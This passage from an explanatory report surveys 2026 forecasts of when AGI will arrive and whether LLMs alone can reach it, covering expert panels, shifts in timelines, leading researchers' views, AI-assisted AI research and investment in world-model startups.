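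In the reasoning section, 61.8% of respondents said that symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning. That is about 160 people, or a third of the full sample. It is unclear what they meant by half. A coding agent's harness is mostly explicit rules, but the neural network uses most of the agent's computing, so the agent could count as mostly symbolic or mostly neural.

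Only 23.7% of respondents thought that reasoning requires a formal system and a solver, so many of those who wanted a large symbolic share had a looser definition in mind. Respondents agreed more on combining the two traditions, and about 77% rated the integration of learning and reasoning as very important.

### Newer forecasts

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly asks experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with strong records of prediction) about the future of AI. It uses an unusually precise definition of AGI: a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

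In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert surveyed in April and May 2026 gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happens, the median forecast date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying the median forecasts gives an overall chance of roughly 40% by 2050 and 20% by 2039. The survey's definition of AGI leaves out physical work, so an LLM that could not do physical tasks might still qualify. The forecasts also don't cover which kind of system AGI will be.

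Dates from different forecasts often refer to different events:

| Forecast | Event | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| State of AI Report, October 2026 | "AGI", with no definition | 2027 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, early 2026 | An AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than its AI ones | Mid-2028 |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI as LEAP defines it, if it comes before 2100 | 2047 |
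| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | The same | 2050 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| The same researchers | Machines could fully automate every occupation | 2116 |

The last two rows are the oddest, because a machine better at every task could presumably do every job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats such differences as framing effects, in which the wording of a question changes the answer. It also notes that AI experts have no track record in predicting AGI. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, objects that nobody will be able to score the State of AI Report's prediction without a definition. The report did score its ten predictions from the previous year, counting two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

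### How views moved in 2026

Most forecasters now expect faster progress than they did a year ago. LEAP asked 264 experts and superforecasters in summer 2025, and again in spring 2026, how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade and 8 a technology of the century. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Both increases were modest, but the panel answered before the mathematical results of the autumn.

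Most well-known individual forecasters moved their dates for AGI later during 2025, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. But from January to April 2026, everyone in its comparison who changed their forecast moved it earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's date for an automated programmer from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the group's next update moved its forecasts slightly earlier again.

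They had good reason to move, because recent forecasts had mostly underestimated the pace of progress. In late 2025 the median LEAP expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, though that was only five problems out of 15.

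The spring survey had a similar problem. It asked experts to forecast the longest software tasks, measured in human working time, that a model could complete 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. An Anthropic model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and things they expected within six months tended to take between six and 18 months. Todd found that he had underestimated progress too.

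These errors are some evidence in favour of LLMs, since LLM-based systems produced most of the progress that people failed to predict. They are weaker evidence about AGI, because the models that beat forecasts on programming benchmarks still fell short of Epoch's standard for its own staff.

One forecast did test beliefs about LLMs fairly directly. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, which include the Riemann hypothesis. Forecasters who gave high odds mostly thought that improved LLMs would be enough, especially with tools such as Lean, while those who gave low odds often argued that the LLM paradigm could not do it. The Riemann proof settled the question about 14 years early, and the forecasters who gave high odds were right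 about the method. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, writes that the announcement was a huge surprise even after the year's earlier results, and not only to critics such as Marcus.

### What leading researchers expect

Yann LeCun was still calling LLMs a dead end in July 2026, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, complains about people who respond to each AI achievement by naming a new one that would really impress them. The complaint is fair against anyone who said that LLMs would never do original mathematics, but it is weaker against LeCun's main argument, which is about predicting the consequences of actions in the physical world.

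Martin Hebert, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gives an example of that argument in ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026). He says chatbots can't pick up a coffee mug because doing so involves geometry, movement and contact. His example is already dated, since GPT-6 Astra can direct a simulated arm, though it needs a few hand-written functions to do so and often fails.

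Rich Sutton still objects to LLMs mainly because they stop learning after release, so he could partly agree with people who want to add continual learning to them.

According to Transformer, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, describes 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, and says that AI has now returned to research, "just with big computers". He judges that more scaling will not be enough, but does not identify the missing idea.

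Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind is close to the middle. He said on a podcast that existing techniques might scale up to AGI "with some innovation", and put the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at about 50%. Those ideas could be additions to an LLM, so his estimate is not the probability that something else will replace LLMs.

Others expect the current approach to go most or all of the way to AGI. In early 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AGI "could come as early as 2026" (Fortune, 2025). Todd argued this more fully in 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*. He identified four sources of progress (larger pretraining runs, RL, more thinking time and better agent software) and expected all four to continue until at least 2028. He added that new sources had appeared every couple of years. He concluded that the resulting systems might be able to automate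 AI research, whether or not anyone called them AGI.

The four sources have continued so far, which supports Todd's argument. But he extrapolates from trends, and they can't show whether AGI requires some ability that lies outside them. Most of these people also have a stake in the answer. Amodei's company sells LLMs, while LeCun and Sutton have founded companies on the premise that LLMs are not enough.

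### Whether LLMs could invent their successor

Even if researchers are right that AGI needs a new paradigm, people may not have to find it themselves. LLMs that become good enough at AI research might discover how to build a system that learns continually, or an architecture nobody has considered. Adam Marblestone told the publication Transformer that scaling need not solve continual learning automatically, because a scaled-up model "might invent a way to solve continual learning". The companies with the best LLMs could then reach the next paradigm first, even if LLMs could not become AGI themselves.

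Marblestone doubts that this will happen soon, because he thinks LLMs will find it too hard to go outside the current paradigm. The mathematical results of 2026 weaken his argument, since Claude combined ideas in ways that its human collaborator could not follow in detail. However, a checker can test a new proof directly, while testing a new architecture requires expensive training runs, and a design that does better at small scale may do worse at large scale. The direct evidence still supports Marblestone's view, since frontier models fell far short of human researchers in the test that Owen and Bye describe.

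AI could speed up AI research considerably even if researchers stay within the current paradigm. Genewein and colleagues attribute most past gains in algorithmic efficiency to many small improvements, not to a few breakthroughs like the transformer. They estimate that better algorithms, better chips and more spending together increase the effective computing power for AI about tenfold each year. If AI research agents raised that rate, the faster progress would produce better agents, which could raise it again. Genewein and colleagues think this loop is possible, but say that the automation of AI research has only just begun and that nobody knows when bottlenecks would slow the loop.

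Google DeepMind has given mixed accounts of how much AI is speeding up its own AI progress. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported.

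The two statements may be compatible if he was counting any help AI gives in building its successors, while the October report concerned changes in the overall rate of progress. Faster coding may not raise that rate much if researchers spend most of their time waiting for computing power or deciding what to test. The October report is better evidence because it came with measurements.

### Money as a sign of belief

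Investors have put large sums into the alternatives, although this doesn't show that the ideas work. In 2026, AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion, Ineffable Intelligence $1.1 billion and World Labs $1 billion. AMI had no plans for revenue when it raised the money, according to Transformer.

An investor can back a company without thinking it likely to succeed. World Labs raised money at a reported valuation of $5 billion. If success would make the company worth $500 billion and failure would make it worthless, an investor who paid that price would break even on average with a 1% chance of success, ignoring later share issues and the years of waiting.

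Some investors have other reasons to invest. The British government's Sovereign AI (2026) fund is backing Ineffable and offers the startups it supports access to the country's largest AI supercomputers. The fund aims to keep ambitious founders in Britain, which would be a reason to invest even if RL from scratch were unlikely to succeed. Fashion may also influence investment. Alexandre LeBrun, AMI's chief executive, predicted in March that within six months every company would call itself a world-model company to raise funding.

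ABC News reports that investors are committing trillions of dollars to leading LLM developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI. The three startups' combined $3.13 billion is about 0.3% of $1 trillion. This gap overstates how much more confidence investors have in LLMs, because LLM developers need data centres to serve existing customers, while a research company mainly pays for experiments.

LLM developers also invest in alternatives. Google builds the Genie world models, and OpenAI recently hired Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the original transformer paper, to study new architectures. Outsiders can't tell how much these companies spend on such projects.

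### A forecast with stated criteria

In mid-November 2026, FutureSearch (2026) estimated a 15% probability that AMI Labs would publicly demonstrate, before 1 January 2028, a system based on a world model that outperforms frontier LLM-based systems. To count, the result must come from a widely recognised benchmark, a competition or an independently verified evaluation.

Several recent results would not have met the criteria. In October, researchers linked to AMI reported that a JEPA model with 109 million parameters had beaten Qwen2.5-72B, an LLM more than 600 times larger. But they used their own measure, Qwen2.5 is well behind the frontier, and the work was an academic paper, not an official AMI release. The two-level planner tested on a Franka arm was not compared with a frontier LLM.

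AMI may also have little reason to seek such a contest. Its leaders don't expect a product for about five years, and LeBrun calls world models and LLMs "complementary", a milder position than LeCun's. LLMs are also improving at the tasks where a world model should be most likely to beat them. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo's simulated tasks. GPT-6 Astra had scored 51.6% on them in Si and colleagues' test, though the two setups may differ.

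The 15% applies to one company, AMI, over about 13 months, so it is not the probability that world models will ever overtake LLMs. A single benchmark win by AMI would count even if its system could do nothing else, but a win by Google or a university would not.
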